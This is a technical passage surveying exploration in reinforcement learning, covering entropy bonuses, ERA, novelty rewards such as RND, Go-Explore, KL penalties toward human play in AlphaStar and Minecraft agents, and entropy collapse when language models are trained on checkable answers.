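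Yu and colleagues cite Eysenbach and Levine (2021), who showed in theory and in experiments that maximum-entropy policies are robust to certain changes in the environment's dynamics and reward. In the worst case for the reward, an opponent changes r to r − τ log π(a). The more concentrated the policy is on an action, the more the opponent can take away, so a spread-out policy loses less.

This robustness may not require counting future entropy. Yu and colleagues trained SAC and SACLite to cross a square arena, then added an L-shaped obstacle that neither had encountered. Over 500 test episodes, the average return was 9.46 for SAC and 9.68 for SACLite. Since both methods used entropy in the policy update, the test does not show how a policy trained without any entropy term would have done. The Minitaur robot learned on flat ground and then walked up a slope, through wooden blocks and down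 steps. Haarnoja and colleagues attributed this to entropy, but they also reported no comparison with a robot trained without it.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, did include that comparison. They trained PPO to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with ten runs for each of five initial values of τ, including zero. Whenever τ started above zero, it fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training. They then added noise to the policy's observations and measured how much its performance worsened.

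On the Lorenz system, policies trained with more entropy were more robust to the noise. On the other system, moderate values of τ helped, but the largest value made the policy less robust again. All the policies had the same objective for the last three quarters of training, so early entropy must have affected which solution they reached. The more robust policies also tended to have smaller network weights, which limit how sharply an action can change in response to a small change in the observation. This is a plausible explanation for their robustness, but the experiment shows only a correlation. PPO uses entropy only as a bonus, so these results support entropy regularization in general and not the maximum-entropy objective in particular.

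### Guaranteeing randomness without rewarding it

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) enforces a minimum entropy without including entropy in the reward or the loss. Its method, ERA, changes the last step of the policy network, which converts raw outputs into standard deviations. Since a Gaussian's entropy depends only on its standard deviations, a minimum entropy sets a lower limit on the sum of their logarithms. ERA starts every motor at the largest permitted standard deviation, calculates how much total narrowing the minimum entropy allows, and uses a softmax to divide that amount among the motors. One motor can therefore become more precise only if others become less so. With six motors and an entropy target of −0.5 for each, a typical standard deviation is about 0.15. If one motor's falls to 0.05, the other five must average about 0.18. ERA also corrects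 for the entropy lost when actions are squeezed into their permitted range.

With this limit in place, Kang and colleagues removed the entropy terms from the critics' targets and the policy update. This improved SAC's performance by more than 25% on difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, and by more than 30% on HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks. Early endings cannot explain the gain on HumanoidBench, because Kang and colleagues had turned them off for both methods.

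They also tried a range of entropy targets on four of the humanoid and dog tasks, with five seeds each, and ERA outperformed SAC at every target. SAC with its entropy term removed also did worse than ERA, which they attributed to insufficient exploration. Randomness therefore still helped on these tasks, but the objective didn't need to reward it.

ERA gives up some of the flexibility Haarnoja and colleagues wanted. It keeps the policy's total entropy nearly the same in every state, measured before the actions are squeezed into range, so the policy can shift randomness between motors but cannot make all of them precise at once. ERA still made large gains on the benchmarks' humanoids and dogs, which have 19 to 61 motors. This limit could matter more for a vehicle with only steering and throttle, which may need precise control of both at a critical moment.

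## Montezuma's Revenge and other games where random actions are not enough

On some Atari games, A3C scored next to nothing even with its entropy bonus. Mnih and colleagues tested their trained programs from starting points taken from human play. The table compares A3C, without its memory component, with three forms of deep Q-learning:

| Game | A3C | Gorila | Double DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
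| Montezuma's Revenge | 67 | 84 | 42 | 22 |
| Venture | 23 | 523.4 | 21 | 200 |
| Freeway | 0.1 | 10.2 | 28.8 | 0.2 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and treasure in a maze of rooms full of deadly obstacles. A key is worth 100 points, and none of the four methods averaged that many.

Freeway gives a point only for getting a chicken across a busy road. The chicken can go forward, go back or stay put, so a random policy goes back as often as forward and rarely gets across. If a policy already favors going forward, adding entropy makes it less likely to score. But Dueling DQN also failed on Freeway, although it differs from Double DQN mainly in network layout. The failure is therefore not specific to policy gradients or entropy bonuses.

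### The odds of guessing a sequence

Suppose a game gives a reward only for one exact sequence of n actions, with m choices at each step. A uniformly random policy finds it with probability m⁻ⁿ. With Atari's 18 actions and a sequence of ten, the policy succeeds about once in 3.6 trillion attempts.

A larger entropy coefficient τ does not improve these odds. Until a reward arrives, and as long as the value estimates are zero, only the entropy term changes A3C's policy. Whatever the size of τ, this term pushes the policy towards the uniform one, whose odds are m⁻ⁿ.

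Real games are easier, because many different action sequences lead to the same place. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that a random agent finds the first key in Montezuma's Revenge once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. A3C probably reached that key many times in four days of training, so its score of 67 does not mean it never got a reward. The rewards may have been too rare to influence the policy much.

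Ordinary methods learn the early part of the game with enough experience. Burda and colleagues' version of PPO averaged 2,497 points after 1.97 billion frames. Going further is difficult because later rewards can be hundreds of precise actions apart. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that A3C and three other standard methods scored 2,500 or less with up to 22 billion frames, and that none finished the first level.

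### Random actions and new places

Entropy measures how random the agent's actions are, not how many states it visits. In a long corridor where the agent can step left or right, a policy that picks each direction with equal probability has the highest possible entropy, 0.69 nats per step. After 100 steps, it is on average about 8 cells from where it started and has visited about 16 different cells. A policy that always steps right has zero entropy and visits 101 cells in the same number of steps.

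An agent that picked a direction at random at the start of each episode and kept to it would soon reach both ends of the corridor. Plappert and colleagues got this kind of consistency by adding noise to a robot's network parameters once per episode.

A3C's entropy bonus depends only on the policy's action probabilities, not on how often the agent has visited a room. Soft actor-critic does not reward the agent for reaching new rooms either.

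### Rewards for novelty

A direct way to encourage coverage is to give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If it has visited a state n times, the extra reward could be 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. But Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so most counts would never exceed one.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, estimates familiarity with two neural networks. The first, f, has random parameters that never change and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce that list from the screens the agent has seen. The novelty reward for reaching a new state s′ is the prediction error

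i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The error is small for screens like those f̂ has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. PPO then maximizes a weighted sum of the novelty reward and the game's own reward.

Earlier methods rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next screen, which can trap it in front of anything random. The standard example is a television showing static, where the next image is always unpredictable. RND avoids this trap because it predicts a fixed function of the screen already in view.

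Burda and colleagues saw the trap in Montezuma's Revenge when they used next-screen prediction. They trained with "sticky actions", meaning the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. Near a doorway, the agent could not predict which room it would end up in, and it went back and forth between the two.

The return from the game's score stops at "game over", while the novelty return continues into the next game. If the score return also continued, the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat. Because the novelty return continues, the agent doesn't lose all its future novelty rewards if it dies attempting a risky jump towards an unexplored room.

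These are the final average scores on six games with rare rewards:

| Game | PPO | PPO with next-screen prediction | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

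RND's default settings included an entropy coefficient of 0.001, so it supplemented the entropy bonus rather than replacing it. RND produced large gains on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Private Eye, but none on Solaris or Pitfall.

An agent that received only the novelty reward, and no information about its score, found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. In four of five runs with the best settings, its highest return was 6,700, well above the average for PPO trained on the score. It did not keep scoring this well, because interactions stopped earning the novelty reward once they became familiar.

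*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared novelty rewards on Montezuma's Revenge. All of them clearly beat epsilon-greedy exploration, but an older method based on approximate visit counts matched newer ones such as RND, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. The comparison used RND's reward without some of the RND paper's other techniques, so part of that paper's result may come from those techniques and from the amount of training.

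### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the remaining failures of novelty rewards to two problems, the first of which they call detachment. Suppose an agent starts each game between two mazes. Novelty rewards draw it halfway through the west maze before it wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. The route back to the unexplored half of the west maze is now familiar, so following it earns no reward, and the network has probably forgotten how to do so. As in premature convergence, the agent has abandoned a promising option too early, but it did so because a reward ran out rather than because one action came to dominate.

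The second problem, derailment, is that the random actions an agent needs for exploring also stop it from returning to places worth exploring. Suppose such a place is 200 precise actions away and a single wrong action ruins the attempt. If 1% of actions are wrong, the agent arrives in 13% of attempts, but then makes only about one random move in its next 100 steps. If 5% are wrong, it would explore more on arrival, but it arrives only once in about 28,500 attempts.

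A policy could in principle act precisely on the way to a new area and randomly once it arrives. But in *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues point out that neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, so the policy may have low entropy where it should be exploring. An entropy bonus has the same weight throughout, so it is hard to find a coefficient that suits both the route and the new area.

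Their method, Go-Explore, separates the two parts. It keeps an archive of "cells", each a group of similar game states, together with the best route found to each. In the simplest version, two states share a cell if their screens look the same after the program has reduced them to tiny greyscale images. The program repeats these steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has visited less.
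2. It returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game.
3. It takes random actions for up to 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in a consistent direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the stored route to a known cell if the new one scores higher or is equally good and shorter.

This phase uses no neural network. In the 2019 experiments, it finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs, each 1.2 billion frames long. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that let the player stay in the treasure room and keep collecting gems. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded those routes from the next phase.

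The stored routes are fixed lists of actions, so they fail as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. A second phase trains a network with PPO, starting near the end of a successful route. Once the network scores as well as the route from there, the program moves the starting point back a little, repeating this until the network can play from the beginning. Each stage leaves only a short distance to the next reward, so the network never has to find a long sequence of actions by chance.

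Ecoffet and colleagues report these average scores on Montezuma's Revenge in the 2020 paper, all tested with sticky actions:

| Information that defines a cell | Way of returning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced screen image | Restoring a saved game | 43,791 |
| Position, room, level and keys | Restoring a saved game | 1,731,645 |
| Position, room, level and keys | Trained policy | 97,728 |

The best earlier result under the same test conditions was 11,618, and the human record was 1.2 million. But the first two versions, unlike RND, had the advantage of restoring saved games while exploring and facing sticky actions only in the second phase. They also used far more experience, with 10 billion frames for the second phase alone. The third version shows that the approach can work without restoring saved games, though its cells relied on knowledge of the game.

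That third version ran into premature convergence. Despite an entropy bonus, its policy sometimes put nearly all its probability on a few actions and could no longer reach the next cell on its route. The researchers therefore made the policy more random only when the agent was late reaching that cell. If the agent is k steps late, the program divides the logits by 1 + (0.01k)². Two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1% would shift to 91% and 9% when the agent is 100 steps late, and to 61% and 39% when it is 300 steps late.

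A simulated robot arm task provides more direct evidence of derailment. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only if it succeeded. Ordinary PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and PPO with a count-based novelty reward found none in two billion. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and its second phase produced a reliable policy in 99% of runs.

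The novelty-seeking agents had discovered how to grasp the object in all 20 runs that the researchers examined. In 18 of them, however, the agent touched the object with one finger at least ten times as often as it grasped the object with both, even though grasping usually earned more novelty reward. This is consistent with derailment, but a skill that is slow to learn would produce much the same pattern.

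### Small rewards that hide larger ones

An agent can also find rewards easily and still miss the best one. *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Shann and colleagues, 2018) tested this on large grids where the agent started in the top left corner and the bottom right corner held a reward of 1. In the deceptive version, small rewards were scattered across the middle. Collecting any reward ended the episode.

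Their remedy pushes the policy away from what it did recently. It changes the training loss L to

L − α E[D(π, π′)]

where π′ is a recent policy, D measures how far the two policies are apart, and α sets the strength of the push. PPO limits the distance between successive policies, whereas this term rewards it. Unlike an entropy bonus, it can lead to new behaviour without making individual actions more random, because a nearly deterministic policy can satisfy it by switching to a different action.

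The table gives average rewards over the last ten episodes for DQN, with epsilon-greedy exploration, and for DQN with the diversity term:

| Grid | DQN, no small rewards | DQN, small rewards | Diversity, no small rewards | Diversity, small rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.202 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.604 |
| 200 × 200 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.208 |

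On the 200 × 200 grid without small rewards, the problem is that the agent never sees a reward. On the 50 × 50 grid, DQN sometimes reaches the far corner when there are no small rewards on the way, but never when there are, because it settles for them, which is premature convergence. The diversity term completely solves the first problem on these grids, but only partly solves the second.

The grid experiments did not include a learner with an entropy bonus, but Hong and colleagues also tested A2C, a version of A3C that keeps the bonus, on Atari. In Freeway, A2C stayed at the starting position, while agents with the diversity term quickly found the reward across the road. The diversity term did not improve results on Montezuma's Revenge.

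Montezuma's Revenge also contains a deceptive choice. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors, giving up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. Burda and colleagues found that RND's novelty reward was too small to outweigh that loss, so their agent only rarely found the right strategy. The agent had already seen plenty of rewards by this point, but pursuing them led it away from the end of the level.

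Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many ordinary actions lose a few points. Ecoffet and colleagues describe how standard agents learn to stand still or pace near the start. Doing nothing is the best behaviour these agents have tried, and a more random policy would mostly lose points before it found any treasure. Go-Explore adds a new cell to its archive even if it lost points getting there, so the penalties do not stop it from exploring. Without knowledge of the game, it averaged 6,954 points, slightly more than the average human.

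## AlphaStar and Minecraft agents that start from human play

When random actions rarely reach a reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge, researchers can first train a policy to imitate human players and then start reinforcement learning from that policy. DeepMind did this for the strategy game StarCraft II and OpenAI for Minecraft. Both projects also penalized the policy for moving away from human behaviour, using a penalty closely related to the entropy bonus. Language models similarly start reinforcement learning from a policy trained to imitate human text.

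### From a uniform reference to a human one

The KL divergence of a policy π from another policy q is

KL(π‖q) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / q(a) )

If q is the uniform policy over n actions, every q(a) is 1/n, and the divergence becomes

KL(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π)

An entropy bonus with weight τ has the same effect as a penalty with weight τ on the KL divergence from the uniform policy, because the two differ only by the constant τ log n, where n is the number of actions. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) point out this equivalence in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* and question whether the uniform policy is a sensible target when there are many possible actions.

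The alternative is to put a reference policy, π_ref, in place of the uniform one. With β as the weight of the penalty, the learner maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Expanding the logarithm splits the penalty into two parts:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(a) log π_ref(a)

The first part is an ordinary entropy bonus. *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs* (2022) notes that the second acts like a change to the rewards. It lowers the reward for each action a by β log(1/π_ref(a)), which is 0.01β for an action the reference takes 99% of the time and 4.6β for one it takes 1% of the time.

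By the same argument as in soft actor-critic, r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must be the same for every action under the best policy. Therefore

π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With a uniform reference, this reduces to the earlier exp(r/τ) formula. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference, and as β shrinks, it approaches the best action. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this optimum comes from the objective itself and not from any particular training algorithm. Neu and colleagues derived the same form for problems with many steps, with the advantage, calculated under the penalty, in place of the reward.

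### Three actions, one of them senseless

Suppose actions A, B and C again earn 0.8, 1.0 and 0, and C is a senseless action, such as throwing away a tool. People choose A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. The table shows the best policy under an entropy bonus and under a KL penalty for departing from human play, each with a weight of 0.5. The first pair of columns shows the policies before the learner has found any reward, when all actions look equally good.

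| Action | Entropy bonus, no reward yet | KL penalty, no reward yet | Entropy bonus, rewards known | KL penalty, rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 60% | 37.1% | 50.7% |
| B | 33.3% | 39% | 55.4% | 49.1% |
| C | 33.3% | 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The difference matters most before the first reward. If that reward is 100 steps away and choosing C even once ruins the attempt, the human policy reaches it in 37% of attempts. Until a reward arrives, an entropy bonus of any size pushes the policy toward uniform, and the uniform policy reaches the reward in about one in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

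The KL penalty already has a drawback in this example. Because people prefer A, the policy chooses B, the best action, less often than it would under the entropy bonus.

This cost becomes much larger if people hardly ever choose the best action. Under the KL penalty, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is

π(B)/π(A) = [ π_ref(B)/π_ref(A) ] × exp( (r(B) − r(A)) / β )

Suppose people choose A almost always and B once in a million times. With β at 0.5, B's extra reward of 0.2 raises its probability from 1 in a million to about 1.5 in a million. For B to become as likely as A, its reward would have to exceed A's by β log(10⁶), or 13.8β, which is 6.9 here. Alternatively, if the difference in reward stayed at 0.2, β would have to fall to about 0.014.

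*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference does, and presents this as protection against collapse. But that probability could be as low as one in a million, and the learner might then never discover the reward that justifies departing from the reference.

### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player sees only the enemy units that their own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the agent AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar took thousands of actions before learning whether it had won.

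The AlphaStar paper gives an example of why random exploration fails in StarCraft II. Suppose a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To learn that aircraft are worth building, it would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps. Similarly, in the gridworld of Ahmed and colleagues, policies between the mediocre solution and the best one performed worse than both.

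Vinyals and colleagues began AlphaStar's training with imitation. They trained one network for each of StarCraft II's three races to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games that much stronger players had won. The resulting policies could build every type of unit and varied their play from game to game. On the official game server, they ranked above 84% of players on average.

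Reinforcement learning started from these policies, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A KL penalty towards the imitation policy applied throughout. The loss also included a standard entropy bonus, which the KL penalty supplemented rather than replaced.

The researchers also gave the network a summary, z, of the strategy used in a human game. It listed the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In some training games, AlphaStar earned extra reward for following z closely. This kept it practising whole strategies that it might otherwise have dropped, whereas an entropy bonus only varies individual actions. In its official matches, AlphaStar received no summary and chose its own strategy.

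### The league

An agent that trains against copies of itself can also settle on a strategy too early. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how the agent practises the strategies that are easiest to improve and neglects the rest. The neglected strategies then perform worse, so the agent has even less reason to use them. It can also cycle through strategies, learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones.

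The researchers therefore trained a league of twelve agents and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents. The three main agents, one for each race, played half their games against past members of the league, facing the hardest to beat more often. They played another 35% of their games against current main agents. The other nine agents were trained to find weaknesses, either in the main agents or in the league as a whole. From time to time, the program reset these nine to the imitation policy, which returned them to the full range of human strategies. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 players.

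The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players on the server. To measure what the human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no weakness-seeking agents. They added the uses of human data one at a time:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
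| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary z | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" and "elite" opponents score 418 and 603. AlphaStar trained without human data was therefore much worse than the "very easy" opponent after 10 billion training steps.

Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation policy when nothing kept the agent near human behaviour, but 464 with the penalty for straying from it. This is strong evidence that the penalty helped beyond the benefit of starting from human play. The experiment added z last, so it does not show how much z would have helped without the penalty. It also did not test the entropy term separately.

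The league made a smaller difference in the same simplified setting. Adding both kinds of weakness-seeking agents raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

### Video PreTraining

Minecraft is an open-ended game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained agents that used a mouse and keyboard as people do, with 20 actions per second. Even collecting a log from a tree directly ahead takes 60 consecutive attack actions. A random policy that attacks half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

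Online videos of Minecraft show what happens on screen but not which keys the player pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play while software recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video. A second network, the pretrained policy, learned from the labelled video to predict a player's next action from past frames alone.

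Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, or 12,000 actions. The agent has to make wooden, then stone, then iron tools, using a furnace to smelt the iron, before it can mine diamonds deep underground. It received a reward for each item along the way, but thousands of actions could separate one reward from the next.

In these runs, a KL penalty towards the pretrained policy replaced the usual entropy bonus. Baker and colleagues considered random exploration infeasible with so many possible actions and such rare rewards. They wanted the agent to act like a human player when all its actions seemed equally good, because human habits are far more likely than random actions to lead to new situations.

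The penalty was also meant to prevent forgetting. The pretrained policy had learned from videos of people smelting iron, so it might be able to smelt once it had the materials. But the agent had to learn many earlier steps first, and the updates for those steps changed the same network. It could lose the ability to smelt before it reached a situation where smelting earned a reward. Unlike premature convergence, this could happen even if no other action seemed better than smelting.

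In the experiments, a large penalty stopped the agent from maximizing reward, while a small one failed to protect its skills. The penalty's weight therefore started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each iteration, falling to roughly 0.03 after about 4,000 iterations.

### Results with and without the human policy

Baker and colleagues compared four agents, two of which started from a version of the pretrained policy fine-tuned on videos of the early game.

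| Starting policy | Extra term in the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Entropy bonus, τ = 0.01 | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Pretrained | KL penalty | Reward of about 13; reached iron ore and furnaces |
| Pretrained, then early-game videos | KL penalty | Reward of about 25; made diamond pickaxes |
| Pretrained, then early-game videos | None | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

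The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of games.

The second agent got as far as building a furnace but never learned to smelt iron in it. Baker and colleagues think the pretrained policy was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when the agent had the right materials. This explanation fits the example of an action that people choose once in a million times, because the agent hardly ever samples the action that earns the reward. Extra training on early-game videos improved the starting policy enough for the third agent to get past this point.

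The fourth agent stalled after about 100,000 games. It collected only the four items it could already obtain before reinforcement learning. Getting better at collecting them apparently made it lose skills that had not yet earned a reward, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe.

But forgetting may not be the whole explanation. At the other agents' learning rate, the fourth agent did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers tried five rates and reported the best, which was about a seventh of that rate. They suspect that the penalty also prevents overly large changes early in training, as clipping does in PPO. Each result comes from a single training run, although the differences are large.

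The agent with an entropy bonus started from a random policy, and no pretrained agent used the bonus. The results therefore show that both pretraining and the KL penalty helped, but not how an entropy bonus would have affected a pretrained agent.

Other work supports the forgetting explanation. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) found that ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to use what a pretrained agent knows. Methods that preserve this knowledge raised the best score on NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game, from about 5,000 to 10,000 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that were also trained to keep imitating their earlier behaviour learned faster and scored higher than agents fine-tuned the ordinary way or trained from scratch.

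Human data is not always necessary in Minecraft. The agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned to collect diamonds from scratch, training partly on its own predictions of the game. But its version of Minecraft made blocks easier to break, because a random policy rarely holds down a key long enough to break one. The random policy's failure in Baker and colleagues' experiment therefore depended on both the learning method and the controls.

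### Which policy comes first in the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two policies matters. Baker and colleagues write their penalty as KL(π_ref‖π), with the pretrained policy first, so the exponential formula above does not apply exactly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy for this order:

π(a) = β π_ref(a) / (λ − r(a))

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-action example with β at 0.5, the result is almost the same as before, with 50.4% for A, 49.3% for B and 0.4% for C.

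The two orders differ much more for rare actions. If people choose B once in a million times, it becomes as likely as A when its reward is 2β higher with the reference first, and 13.8β higher with the policy first. With the reference first, the penalty is mainly for dropping human actions, and adding a new one increases it only slightly as long as the old ones remain. Finding the new action by sampling is equally hard with either order.

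This order also protects a human action more strongly when the policy has almost stopped taking it. The penalty changes the logit of action a at the rate β(π_ref(a) − π(a)), which isn't multiplied by π(a), the factor that weakens the entropy bonus for rare actions. Suppose people take an action 1% of the time and the policy's probability of taking it has fallen to one in a million. The penalty then raises the action's logit about a thousand times as fast as it would if the trained policy came first. The agent cannot practise a skill like smelting until it has a furnace and iron ore, so the penalty probably protects that skill less directly, by limiting changes to the shared network.

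*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses the other order for the penalty, to keep its Minecraft agent, Dreamer 4, within "the space of reasonable behaviors". Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside a network that predicts how the game will respond. It never played the real game during training, so it could not check whether a strange action would work there. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of one-hour games and found diamonds in 0.7%. Reinforcement learning improved on imitation most for the hardest items, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

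### What a human reference rules out

AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and aim more accurately at places outside its camera view. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior". That helped keep matches against people fair, but the same penalty would discourage a strong strategy that no human player had used.

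AlphaStar still did more than copy people. Diego Schwimer, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and credited the league. The best Minecraft agent also made iron pickaxes more often than the human players did. An agent can improve greatly on a reference policy learned from human play if people at least occasionally take the actions that a better strategy needs.

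The reference policy does more harm when it is too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a Gaussian reference whose mean action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. When the researchers kept that mean fixed and reduced the standard deviation, training became unstable, and learning slowed or failed. If the trained policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, moving its mean action a distance d from the reference's mean adds d²/(2σ²) to the divergence, where σ is the reference's standard deviation. A move of 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 when σ is 0.5, but 50 when σ is 0.05.

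Reducing β during training, as Baker and colleagues did, lessens this drawback once the agent has found rewards of its own. Galashov and colleagues instead trained the reference alongside the agent and hid some information from the reference, such as the location of the goal. The reference learned habits useful for many goals, such as walking, and this sped up learning on some tasks. But such a reference starts without human knowledge, so it offers little help in finding the first reward.

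## How entropy falls when language models are trained on checkable answers

Like AlphaStar, a large language model starts reinforcement learning from a policy that imitates people. It has learned to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing, so it rarely produces nonsense. During reinforcement learning, its entropy often falls most of the way to zero within a few hundred updates, which researchers call entropy collapse.

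### Texts, tokens and checked answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. The policy is a softmax over the logits of every token in the vocabulary. A rollout is a complete answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

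In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer. For a mathematics problem, it compares that answer with the known one and typically gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It does not check the reasoning, so a faulty argument that ends in the right number gets the full reward.

Most of the experiments in this area use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of PPO that the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the value of each state. GRPO instead has the model answer the same problem several times and compares the answers with one another. An answer with reward R has the advantage

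A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

With eight answers to a problem, the advantages are:

| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Rare successes and rare failures have a large effect on the policy. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

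Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless aside in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. Williams saw the same weakness in REINFORCE on long rollouts.

### Entropy per token and per answer

During training, researchers usually plot the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions in a sample of answers. In Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, this average was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, before reinforcement learning. An even choice between two tokens would have an entropy of 0.69, so the model was already fairly sure of most tokens.

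The entropy of whole answers treats each answer as a single action. It equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an answer, so it grows with length. One of Jin and colleagues' runs ended with an average token entropy of 0.018, which adds up to 18 over a 1,000-token answer. That is the entropy of an even choice among 66 million answers. A model with an average token entropy near zero can therefore still write many different answers, though many of them may differ only in wording.

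The token average can also fall because the model gets more answers right. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split it into two parts:

H(token) = p₊H₊ + p₋H₋

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of correct and wrong answers, and H₊ and H₋ are the average token entropies within each group. Wrong answers had the higher token entropy in all 12 models they compared. When they compared correct and wrong answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12.

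Suppose token entropy is 0.2 in correct answers and 0.4 in wrong ones. If the share of correct answers rises from 25% to 75%, average entropy falls from 0.35 to 0.25, even though entropy within each group hasn't changed.

### The speed of the fall

The broadest measurements come from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Across the experiments they used four algorithms, including GRPO, with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

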